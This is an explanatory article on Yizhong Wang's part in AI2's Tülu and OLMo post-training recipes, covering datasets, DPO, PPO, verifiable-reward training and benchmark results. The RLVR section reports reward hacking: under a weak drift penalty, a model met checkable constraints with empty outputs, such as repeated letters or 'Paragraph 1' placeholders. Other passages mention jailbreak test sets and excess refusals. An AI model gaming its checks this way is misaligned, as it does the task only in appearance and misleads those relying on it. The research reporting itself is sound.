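# Yizhong Wang and AI2's open post-training pipelines: Tülu 3 and OLMo

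## What did Yizhong Wang do in AI2's open model projects?

Yizhong Wang is a computer scientist who studies the data used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He was a doctoral student at the University of Washington from 2019 to 2025, and in January 2023 he also became a student researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. There he started Tülu, a series of openly documented recipes for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. He also co-led the same kind of work for the first version of OLMo, AI2's language model.

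Tülu and OLMo both grew beyond Wang's part in them. The paper on Tülu 3, the 2024 recipe behind AI2's later models, has 23 authors, and Wang was not one of its core contributors. Most claims about what he led come from documents he wrote. The papers' author lists and contribution notes support most of these claims, but they also show that the later OLMo models were other people's work.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

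Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the report on the second OLMo generation, describes training a model with 7 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which has learned facts, grammar and some reasoning but only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

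Post-training is everything after that. In his dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025), Wang uses "post-training" and "alignment" more or less interchangeably for the phase that steers a model towards what people expect of it. "Alignment" here means getting a model to act on human intent and preferences, a more everyday sense than the word has in debates about catastrophic AI risk.

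The usual first step is instruction tuning, or supervised finetuning (SFT). The training set consists of requests paired with good responses. For a request x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the model to lower

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the good response, given the request and the tokens before it. In Wang's setup, only the assistant's side of a conversation counts towards this sum, so the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them.

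Instruction tuning needs somebody to write good responses. Picking the better of two responses is often easier, and preference learning trains on such pairs. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score responses roughly as the judges would. They then have the language model write responses and train it to favour those that score well, often with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is simpler because it skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) notes that most popular models with open recipes had settled on DPO or a variant of it, with AI models supplying the judgements. The Tülu 3 recipe adds a stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct.

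### What "open" covers

Post-training takes far less computing than pre-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report about 47 days for everything up to the base model of their 32-billion-parameter system, and about 9 days for post-training, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. A group without a pre-training budget can therefore take somebody else's base model and do only the later part. That is how Tülu works: its versions mostly start from Llama, a family of models by Meta. (A tülu is a cross between a Bactrian camel and a dromedary, and the early papers have camels in their titles.)

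Llama is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, but Meta does not publish its training data. Walsh and colleagues argue that the weights are only the end product of a long pipeline and are not enough for many kinds of research into how models behave. A fully open model includes its training data, code and recipe. For OLMo 2, they also released the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model taken during training. Ettinger and colleagues call the whole chain the "model flow" and say it lets researchers trace a finished model's reasoning back to the original training data.

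OLMo is therefore more open than Tülu. In *Building the Data Foundation for Open and Sustainable AI Development*, a research statement from around December 2024, Wang describes Tülu as building on community models "without full information about pre-training", while OLMo exposes the pipeline from the beginning. Lambert and colleagues call Tülu 3 "fully-open", which is true of everything they added but not of the underlying Llama 3.1. Even that much openness was unusual at the time. When they checked on 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, had released its post-training data.

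AI2 develops a recipe on Llama, which has strong, readily available base models, and then applies it to OLMo, whose full training history outsiders can inspect. Wang writes that the Tülu work also guided the design of OLMo's pre-training. By his count, Tülu models had more than 250,000 downloads at the time he wrote, and post-trained OLMo models had more than 100,000.

### The datasets that led to Tülu

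Before working on Tülu, Wang built instruction data. Super-NaturalInstructions (2022), on which he and Swaroop Mishra were equal first authors, gathered 1,616 language tasks from 88 contributors and gave each one a written definition with worked examples. One task asks the model to spot small talk in a negotiation. The team wanted to see whether a model trained on some of these tasks could do others from the instructions alone. Wang reports that it could, and that the team's model, Tk-Instruct, outperformed OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had 16 times as many parameters. Performance on unseen tasks also rose log-linearly with the variety of training tasks, so each doubling of variety produced roughly the same gain.

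Writing tasks by hand limits how many and how varied they can be, so Self-Instruct, which Wang led next, had a language model write them. The pipeline starts with a small pool of tasks, draws a few as examples and prompts the model to write similar new instructions. The model then produces inputs and outputs for each instruction, a filter removes the invalid ones, and the rest go back into the pool for another round. Self-Instruct used GPT-3, an OpenAI model without instruction tuning, to generate about 52,000 instructions. Finetuning GPT-3 on its own output made it much better at following instructions. Stanford's Alpaca and many other open models soon used the same method.

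By 2023 researchers could choose among a dozen public instruction datasets. Some repackaged older language benchmarks, some were written by people, some were generated by proprietary models, and some consisted of chatbot conversations that users had shared. Their responses also varied in length. Those in ShareGPT, a collection of shared conversations, were on average about nine times as long as those in Super-NaturalInstructions. Wang writes that it was unclear which datasets worked, how to combine them, and how the resulting models compared with proprietary ones. Tülu began as an attempt to answer these questions by testing twelve datasets, including Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct.

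### Who did what

In his research statement, Wang says he "initiated and co-led" the Tülu series and gives a separate role for each version. The table compares those roles with the author lists in the papers, in his CV dated 4 December (Wang, 2024), and on his old university homepage.

| Project | Role by Wang's own account | Place in the author list |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 1 (2023) | Led | First of 11, equal contribution with Hamish Ivison |
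| Tülu 2 (2023) | Co-led | Second of 11, equal contribution with Ivison |
| First OLMo (2024) | Co-led post-training | Tenth of 43 |
| Tülu 2.5 (2024) | Co-led | Second of 9, after Ivison, no equal-contribution mark |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Advised the team | 21st of 23, not a core contributor |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | No separate claim | Not an author |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | No separate claim | Not an author |

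The account matches the author lists for Tülu 1, which compared the instruction datasets, and Tülu 2, which added DPO. Wang did not work on either alone. In the dissertation he writes that "we" initiated the series, and he thanks Pradeep Dasigi, an AI2 researcher, for close discussion and support on the Tülu projects. His two doctoral advisers, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Noah Smith, also hold AI2 posts and co-authored every paper in the table.

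Ivison deserves more credit than an account centred on Wang would suggest. He joined AI2 as a predoctoral researcher, and Wang's CV lists him as a mentee from April 2022 to September 2023. He shared first authorship of Tülu 1 and is listed first on Tülu 2 and Tülu 2.5, which studied preference data and compared DPO with PPO. He became a core contributor to both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and is the junior researcher who is an author on all seven papers in the series. Wang says he co-led Tülu 2.5. His place as second author is consistent with that, but the only other evidence is his own statement.

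Tülu 3 was a much larger undertaking, and Nathan Lambert's name leads it. Lambert and colleagues mark seven core contributors: Lambert, Jacob Morrison, Valentina Pyatkin, Shengyi Huang, Ivison, Faeze Brahman and Lester James V. Miranda. Wang comes third from the end, next to Smith, Dasigi and Hajishirzi, where papers in this field usually put senior authors. The contributions statement names him twice, once for "mentorship and advising" and once among seven people who developed the SFT model, a job that included training and data curation. It does not list him under preference tuning, reinforcement learning or evaluation. So his own summary, that he "advised a big team", is if anything too modest, since he also did hands-on work on the instruction data, including tracing where the datasets came from and under what licences. (The CV does put an equal-contribution asterisk beside his name,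 and nobody else's, in the Tülu 3 entry. The paper has no such mark for him, and an asterisk on one name alone looks like a slip.)

In the same period, he worked on preference data in a separate project with Miranda, another of his mentees. They asked which response pairs are worth paying a human to judge and which an AI model can judge just as well. Their method, HyPER, predicts how good a reward model a given mix of human and AI judgements would produce, then searches for the best mix. Wang reports that on HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 64.7 on the benchmark RewardBench with human judgements only, 60.6 with AI judgements only and 72.4 with the mix. But the gain may not carry over to finished assistants, because the team found only small differences when it trained language models on such mixes with DPO.

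His role in OLMo is harder to confirm. A short biography on the University of Washington's site repeats that he was "co-leading the post-training efforts", but it reads like text he supplied, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation. He is listed tenth of 43 authors on the first OLMo paper, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. It is clearer which model the claim covers, because Wang cites that paper for the post-trained model, OLMo-Instruct. The paper won a Best Theme Paper award in 2024 at ACL, a leading conference in the field.

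Neither the OLMo 2 paper (Walsh and colleagues) nor the Olmo 3 paper (Ettinger and colleagues) lists Wang as an author. All seven core contributors to Tülu 3 appear on both papers, and four of them (Lambert, Morrison, Ivison and Brahman) are also core contributors to Olmo 3. OLMo 2's post-training builds directly on the Tülu 3 recipe, so it includes some of Wang's work, but his former colleagues carried the recipe forward. Wang describes the Tülu papers after the first as "part of larger team work".

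### Since the dissertation

Wang completed his dissertation in 2025 and wrote in its acknowledgements that he had realised his "dream of a faculty career". In April 2026, the University of Texas at Austin described him as an "incoming Assistant Professor" of computer science, working on large language models, their training methods and applications such as scientific discovery. By June, the university's *Natural Language Processing* page listed him as an assistant professor, but he may not have started yet, since the April profile also gave him that title while calling him "incoming". Some aggregator sites also place him at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, but this is unconfirmed and his university profile doesn't mention it.

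## What did the first Tülu studies find about open training data?

Three Tülu studies between June 2023 and June 2024 tested which public data and training methods turn a base model into a good assistant. A mixture of datasets beat any single one on average, but the choice of base model mattered about as much. OpenAI's closed models had generated much of the best open data. Later models have far surpassed the scores from these studies.

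### Twelve datasets in one format

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) finetuned a separate copy of one base model on each of twelve public instruction datasets. They first converted every dataset to a chat format, with one marker before each user turn, another before each assistant reply and a third at the end of the reply. The markers identified the assistant's tokens, and only those tokens counted towards the training loss.

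The study used Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (7B to 65B) and compared the datasets using the 13B model. The main score averages six tests: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM (school maths), Big-Bench Hard (reasoning), TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages), Codex-Eval (programming) and AlpacaEval (open-ended requests). In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

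The team also built two mixtures. One combined four human-written datasets, and the other added three datasets with responses from OpenAI's models. The Llama models finetuned on the second mixture were the first Tülu models. The table gives some of the 13B results.

| Training data | GSM | TyDiQA | Codex-Eval | AlpacaEval | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – | – |
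| Super-NaturalInstructions | 4.0 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 20.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| CoT (worked reasoning) | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| ShareGPT | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Human-written mixture | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Human-plus-GPT mixture | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

No dataset was best on all six tests. Among the single datasets, five different ones ranked first on at least one test, mostly where their contents resembled the test. The mixture of human and GPT data ranked first on only two tests but had the best average.

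Wang's two earlier datasets had the lowest averages of the twelve. Self-Instruct lowered all five scores that the team could compare with the base model's. Wang and colleagues attribute Self-Instruct's poor results to its generator, GPT-3 without instruction tuning. Alpaca's results support this explanation, since it used the same method with a stronger OpenAI model and averaged 29.0. GPT4-Alpaca, which has responses from GPT-4, averaged 37.6, but most of the improvement over Alpaca came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 21.9 to 63.1.

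### The trouble with GPT-4 as a judge

AlpacaEval deserves less trust than the other tests because a model could raise its score by writing longer answers. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between their 13B models' win rates and the average number of different tokens in a response. They doubted that GPT-4's judgments depended only on token counts, and a longer answer can be a better one.

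Human ratings were another reason for caution. Eighteen researchers and students rated responses to 332 requests. They judged 72.3% of the responses acceptable from a 65B model trained on the human-written mixture, and 68.7% from the 7B Tülu. GPT-4 had ranked the two models in the opposite order, with win rates of 43.4% for the 65B model and 48.6% for the 7B Tülu, although on a different set of requests.

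ShareGPT has a higher average than the human-written mixture when AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 judges, is included. On the other five tests, the human-written mixture leads by 40.1 to 36.3. The human-plus-GPT mixture is ahead of both with or without AlpacaEval, averaging 42.9 on those five tests, so the case for mixing doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgments.

### Base models, ChatGPT and toxicity

Changing the base model affected scores as much as changing the data did. With the human-plus-GPT mixture, models of about 7B averaged 22.2 when built on OPT, 26.2 on Pythia, 38.3 on Llama and 45.7 on Llama 2. The 7B Llama 2 model scored slightly higher than the 13B Llama model. Wang and colleagues point to the amount of pre-training text, which ranged from 180 billion tokens for OPT to 2 trillion for Llama 2. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the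 cause.

Finetuning also did less for larger models. It added 13.3 points on MMLU at 7B but only 0.5 at 65B, where the Big-Bench Hard score fell. The largest model, Tülu 65B, averaged 56.7, against 72.3 for ChatGPT and 86.9 for GPT-4. This contradicted claims from early 2023 that open data had already let small teams match ChatGPT. The gap with ChatGPT was widest in programming (49.4 against 88.4). The paper says Tülu trails ChatGPT on every test, but in its reported scores Tülu 65B is ahead on TyDiQA, by 56.6 to 51.9.

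The team measured safety with ToxiGen, which prompts models to produce hateful text and uses a classifier to count the toxic responses. The 13B base model gave toxic responses 82.6% of the time. Training on the human-written mixture lowered the rate only to 76.9%, while the human-plus-GPT mixture lowered it to 0.1%, far below ChatGPT's 27.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models had overfitted to refusals in the GPT data and declined anything moderately toxic. If so, the 0.1% partly reflects excessive refusals, and the open recipe's safety behaviour came from closed models.

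### Tülu 2 and Direct Preference Optimization

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the second version, described in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, on Llama 2 and trained it on a new mixture of 326,154 examples, a third fewer than before. They used less of the older benchmark material and added newer GPT-generated datasets, a small hand-picked collection and tasks on scientific papers. They also raised the maximum length of a training example from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, which reduced the number of examples cut short from 63,900 to 20.

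The new mixture raised the average at 7B from 47.8 to 54.2, but about two-thirds of that gain came from ToxiGen. At 70B the average rose by less than one point. Scores in maths and on TyDiQA fell at every size.

The other addition was DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues had introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The method starts from the same goal as RLHF: find a model π whose responses earn a high reward r without drifting far from a reference model π_ref, usually the instruction-tuned model. Formally, training should maximise

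E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL term measures the drift and β sets its price. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, but solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

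A reward model learns from pairs by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Z(x) depends only on the request, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log[π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)])].

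At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference model, higher than the rejected response's. The loss depends only on the gap between these two relative probabilities, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model builds the KL constraint into the loss.

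Ivison and colleagues ran DPO for three passes over UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had judged responses from various models. Their 70B model was, to their knowledge, the largest publicly released model trained with DPO at the time. The table shows scores before and after DPO. MT-Bench is another test that GPT-4 marks, with scores out of 10.

| Size | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | TyDiQA | Average of seven tests |
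|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

DPO produced large gains on AlpacaEval at every size, but the 70B model's overall average fell. The main loss was on TyDiQA, probably because both training stages used mostly English data. Responses also became longer, by 40% at 70B. The first study had linked GPT-4's ratings to response length, so some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from longer responses. The 7B model's flat MT-Bench score also suggests this. The team left out results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, because UltraFeedback contained some of its prompts and the DPO models had already seen them.

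### Was PPO worth the trouble?

Rafailov and colleagues had reported that DPO matched or beat PPO-based methods with almost no tuning. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this more widely in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the study known as Tülu 2.5. They started with the instruction-tuned Tülu 2 13B, which averaged 56.8 over six categories of tests, and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO training.

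They tested the data first, training with DPO on 14 preference datasets, and average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best dataset was a version of UltraFeedback that scores qualities such as helpfulness separately and then averages them. Votes from Chatbot Arena were the worst, mainly because training on them cut the safety score from 91.8 to as low as 58.1. No dataset changed the factual knowledge score by more than about a point. They also trained on parts of UltraFeedback with responses from strong, middling and weak models, and the results were similar (57.3, 58.1 and 57.5). The judgements of which response was better seem to have mattered more than the quality of the responses.

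To compare the algorithms, they gave DPO and PPO the same labelled pairs from each of five datasets. DPO learns only from these fixed pairs, whereas PPO also trains on new responses that the model generates during training. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Nearly all of its reported 2.3-point advantage in safety came from Chatbot Arena data, which lowered safety scores less with PPO than with DPO. On the other four datasets, safety scores barely differed.

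Better reward models helped less than the team had expected. Replacing a 13B reward model with a 70B one raised the assistant's average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly by improving its maths scores. Training the 13B reward model on more varied data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the assistant trained with it was slightly worse. Changing the prompts helped only for narrow goals. Using maths prompts from GSM's own training set with a 70B reward model raised the GSM score from 46% to 62%, but adding maths and coding prompts to the general pool slightly lowered the overall average.

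Ivison and colleagues therefore ranked data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. In their best recipe, DPO on UltraFeedback raised the average score from 56.8 to 61.0, switching to PPO raised it to 62.2, and using the larger reward model raised it to 62.8. Ranking data first is convincing, though they tried 14 datasets and only two algorithms, which gave data more chances to make a difference. The rest of the ranking is based on differences of about a point, mostly in one model family.

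A smaller experiment on Llama 3 8B gave 64.1 with DPO and 64.9 with PPO. (The paper's text describes DPO as better there, which looks like a slip.) PPO did somewhat better in these tests, but it needed much more computing and an extra model, and generation during training was slow. The team didn't measure the cost, so the study doesn't show whether PPO is the better choice for a group with a fixed budget.

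### Sending each comparison to a person or a model

If preference data matters most, it also matters who judges the pairs. HyPER, the method from Wang's project with Miranda, treats this choice as a prediction problem. To train it, the team built MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons. Four crowdworkers, two of them with relevant expertise, judged each comparison, and GPT-4 judged them all under the same guidelines.

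The team then made 200 versions of the dataset, each with a different selection of human and GPT-4 labels, and trained a reward model on each. For each version, they counted the comparisons labeled by people, grouped by features such as subject, safety concern and similarity between the two responses. They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the RewardBench score from these counts. For a new dataset, HyPER simulates 500 ways of dividing the labeling between people and GPT-4 and picks the one with the highest predicted score. The predictions were useful but rough, and their rank correlation with the true scores was 0.61.

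Wang gives these RewardBench results:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | Human labels | AI labels | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B | MultiPref | 60.4 | 66.5 | 70.6 |
| Tülu 2 13B | HelpSteer2 | 72.4 | 65.8 | 79.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B | AlpacaFarm | 55.0 | 60.9 | 66.8 |
| Tülu 2 13B | Chatbot Arena | 59.0 | 71.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer2 | 64.7 | 60.6 | 72.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HelpSteer2 | 71.8 | 69.7 | 72.4 |

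The mix always beat the better single source, but on the same data its lead ranged from 7.7 points with Llama to 0.6 with Qwen. People seemed to help most on comparisons of medium difficulty, such as those with moderate safety concerns. Wang suggests that easy cases don't need a person and that people may also get very hard ones wrong.

HyPER was also built to raise RewardBench scores, so other tests are more informative. In one, the reward model had to pick the best of 16 responses to each question. Averaged over five benchmarks, the mix beat the better single source by 1.1 points on MultiPref and 0.2 on both HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm, and lost by 1.1 on Chatbot Arena. The differences that the team found after DPO training were also small. Wang thinks larger datasets may be necessary to see an effect. The Tülu 2.5 results suggest another explanation, that RewardBench scores poorly predict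 how good the finished assistant will be.

### The recipe on the first OLMo

Tülu had so far depended on Llama, and the more open alternatives were weak. In the first Tülu study, Pythia, one of the most open model families of its time, finished almost 20 points behind Llama 2. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stronger base model with public training data and applied the Tülu 2 recipe to the 7B version. The last row of the table shows the Llama 2 model of the same size after the same two stages.

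| Model | MMLU | AlpacaEval | ToxiGen (lower is better) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo base | 28.3 | – | 81.4 | 31.6 |
| After instruction tuning | 47.3 | 57.0 | 14.4 | 41.2 |
| After DPO | 46.2 | 69.3 | 1.7 | 52.0 |
| Tülu 2 with DPO | 50.7 | 85.1 | 0.5 | – |

Instruction tuning brought most of the improvement in MMLU and toxicity, and DPO then cut toxicity further and raised the AlpacaEval win rate. OLMo probably didn't learn enough new facts to explain its 19-point jump on MMLU. Its base score was close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so the model may mostly have learned how to answer them. The final TruthfulQA score may also be unreliable. The paper omits this score for Tülu 2 with DPO because the preference data was contaminated, yet it reports one for OLMo, which it says was trained with the same data and setup.

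OLMo still trailed Tülu 2. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest that this was because Llama 2's pre-training data contained MMLU test questions and because the Tülu mixture was designed for Llama models. The MMLU contamination can't explain the 16-point gap on AlpacaEval, but the data mixture might, and they wrote that OLMo could need its own. They also hoped to rely less on data distilled from other models, because although OLMo's pre-training data was public, it was still fine-tuned partly on the outputs of closed models.

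## How does the Tülu 3 recipe work, and how well?

Tülu 2 still lagged in maths and in following precise instructions. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues set out to close those gaps with Tülu 3. They listed the skills they wanted, collected data for each, and trained Llama 3.1 base models with instruction tuning, DPO and a new stage of reinforcement learning. On the tests they used during development, the models scored slightly higher than Meta's assistants built on the same base models, but they scored lower on tests they had set aside. AI2 has since kept the three training stages for OLMo but changed much of the data.

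### Gathering prompts

The recipe's first stage collects prompts, the requests that later stages train on. The team collected 23.3 million, but almost 22 million were maths problems from one public dataset, OpenMathInstruct 2, and only 50,000 of these problems were used for instruction tuning. Other prompts came from WildChat (real conversations with chatbots), volunteers, paid experts, older language benchmarks and safety research.

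The team filled the remaining gaps with synthetic prompts. A language model tends to repeat itself when it gets the same request thousands of times, so they added a persona, a short description of a person, to each request, using about 250,000 personas from a public collection. When asked to "create a coding problem", the model might write one about splitting a dataset into batches if the persona is a machine learning researcher, or ask for a function that adds up honey yields by hive if the persona is a beekeeper.

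The method produced about 220,000 maths problems, 35,000 Python problems and 30,000 instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The constraints are of the same 25 types as in IFEval, one of the team's development tests, so a high IFEval score is weaker evidence of general instruction following than it appears.

### Instruction tuning, skill by skill

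To choose the instruction data, the team first trained Llama 3.1 on the Tülu 2 mixture and looked for weak skills. For each weak skill, they built a mixture aimed only at that skill, to see roughly how high the score could go. They then merged the mixtures, added or removed datasets where a skill lagged, and reduced the size of the largest datasets. The final mixture has 939,344 prompts.

At 8B, the new mixture raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3 to 60.1. The same model's average is 60.6 elsewhere in the paper, where its MMLU and Big-Bench Hard scores are higher. The team then retrained the 8B model repeatedly, leaving out a different part of the data each time. The table shows the test whose score fell most in each case.

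| Data removed | Test | Score with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 → 74.7 |
| Persona data | IFEval | 72.8 → 53.6 |
| Maths data | GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 → 64.1 |
| WildChat | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 12.4 → 7.5 |

Removing the safety data changed each non-safety score by less than two points, so safety training seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. The persona data mattered mainly for following instructions. The paper says removing it also hurt GSM8K, but in the reported results that score rose slightly, from 76.2 to 76.8.

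### DPO with a correction for length

For the preference stage, the team sampled four responses to each prompt from a pool of models. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The team then paired the response with the highest average rating, labeled "chosen", with a randomly picked lower-rated one, labeled "rejected". This gave 354,192 pairs. The 8B model trained on 271,409 of them and the 70B model on 334,302.

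In 19,444 of the preference pairs, one response came from Tülu's own instruction-tuned model. Such pairs teach the model about the kind of text it produces, and they raised the average score in the team's experiments. Adding new prompts also raised the score, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining existing responses to the same prompts barely changed it.

Standard DPO adds up the change in log-probability over all the tokens in a response, so long responses can have a larger effect simply because they have more tokens. Tülu 3 divides each sum by the response's length, written |y|:

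L = −E[log σ((β/|y_c|) log[π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x)] − (β/|y_r|) log[π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)])].

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 50, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. Standard DPO sums these increases to get 2 and 0.5, a gap of 1.5 in favour of the chosen response, although the model has not learned to prefer its wording. Length-normalised DPO averages them instead, so both values are 0.01 and the gap is zero.

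The evidence that length normalisation helped is weaker than the paper suggests. Starting from an early model that averaged 55.7, the best length-normalised DPO run reached 57.3 and standard DPO reached 55.2. But the team reported six normalised runs and only one standard run, and four of the six failed to beat the starting model. The standard run also made three passes over the data, while the best normalised run made one. With three passes and otherwise identical settings, the normalised version scored 53.4. The number of passes may therefore explain the difference just as well as the formula does.

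### Rewards that a program can check

The last stage, RLVR, replaces the reward model with a program. Earlier researchers had already trained models this way on maths alone, and Lambert and colleagues extended it to several skills within a general-purpose recipe. Training maximises

E[v(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where v(x, y) is 10 if the program confirms that response y is correct and 0 if it doesn't. The second term again penalises drift from the starting model, here the model after DPO.

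For example, the prompt might be "A baker fills 7 boxes with 12 rolls each and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake?" The model writes that 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 + 5 = 89. The program extracts the last number, compares it with the stored answer, 89, and returns a reward of 10. If the model had ended with 79, the reward would have been 0.

Suppose the response's log-probability is −10 under the current model and −12 under the starting model. The drift on this response is 2, and with β = 0.05, the setting for the final 8B model, the penalty is 0.1, which reduces the reward from 10 to 9.9. PPO compares this total with a second model's estimate of the usual reward. If the estimate was 6, the response did better than expected, and PPO makes its tokens more likely. The program doesn't check the working, so a wrong argument that ended in 89 would get the same 10 points.

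The training set had 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from the GSM8K training set, 7,500 from the training set of MATH (a benchmark of competition problems), and 14,973 instructions with IFEval-style constraints. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the program's reward, but the results were noisier and GSM8K scores were lower.

A program can check whether a response meets a constraint without checking whether the response is useful. When the team set β to 0.01, which puts only a light penalty on drift from the starting model, the model learned to meet constraints without giving useful answers. Asked for the length of a pen in centimetres, with two rare words included, it returned only the two words. Asked to use the letter "e" 14 times, it printed 14 copies of the letter. Raising β to 0.1 restored real answers in most of the published examples, but when the prompt required five paragraphs,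 the model still produced the placeholders "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5".

### What each stage added

The table gives scores after instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The models are from 2024, and newer ones of similar size score far higher in maths.

| Test | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 |
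| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 |

DPO produced most of the improvement after instruction tuning, though AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for response length) alone accounts for over two-fifths of DPO's net gain at 8B and more than half at 70B. RLVR improved the skills it trained, especially school maths at 8B, but barely changed the average scores. The team chose the final 8B checkpoint for its MATH and IFEval scores, which slightly favours those two results.

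RLVR looks more impressive on the 405B model, but about half of its gain on MATH only recovered what DPO had lost. The team trained this model later and used only MATH problems for RLVR. DPO had lowered the model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and 75 steps of RLVR raised it to 67.3.

Safety scores fell at both steps. At 8B, most of the loss came from jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The score on one jailbreak set, Do-Anything-Now, fell from 88.3 to 69.7 and then to 62.0. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it fell only from 98.4 to 94.7 over the two steps. The model also did slightly better on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, so some of the change may be a drop in needless refusals.

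The paper doesn't explain the decline. One plausible cause is that GPT-4o rated responses on four criteria, none of which was harmlessness, so a helpful answer to a harmful request could win a comparison. RLVR had no safety reward either. Even so, the final 8B model scored about ten points higher on safety than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Did Tülu 3 beat its rivals?

At 8B, Tülu 3 averaged 65.1, ahead of Llama 3.1 Instruct at 62.9 but behind Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at 66.5. According to the paper's abstract, Tülu 3 surpassed the instruct versions of both, but at this size that is true only of Llama. Qwen's biggest advantage was on MATH, where it scored 69.9 to Tülu 3's 43.7. Some of that gap comes from the base model. When the team ran Tülu 3's instruction tuning on Qwen's 7B base model, the resulting model scored 49.4 on MATH, against 31.5 for the Llama version.

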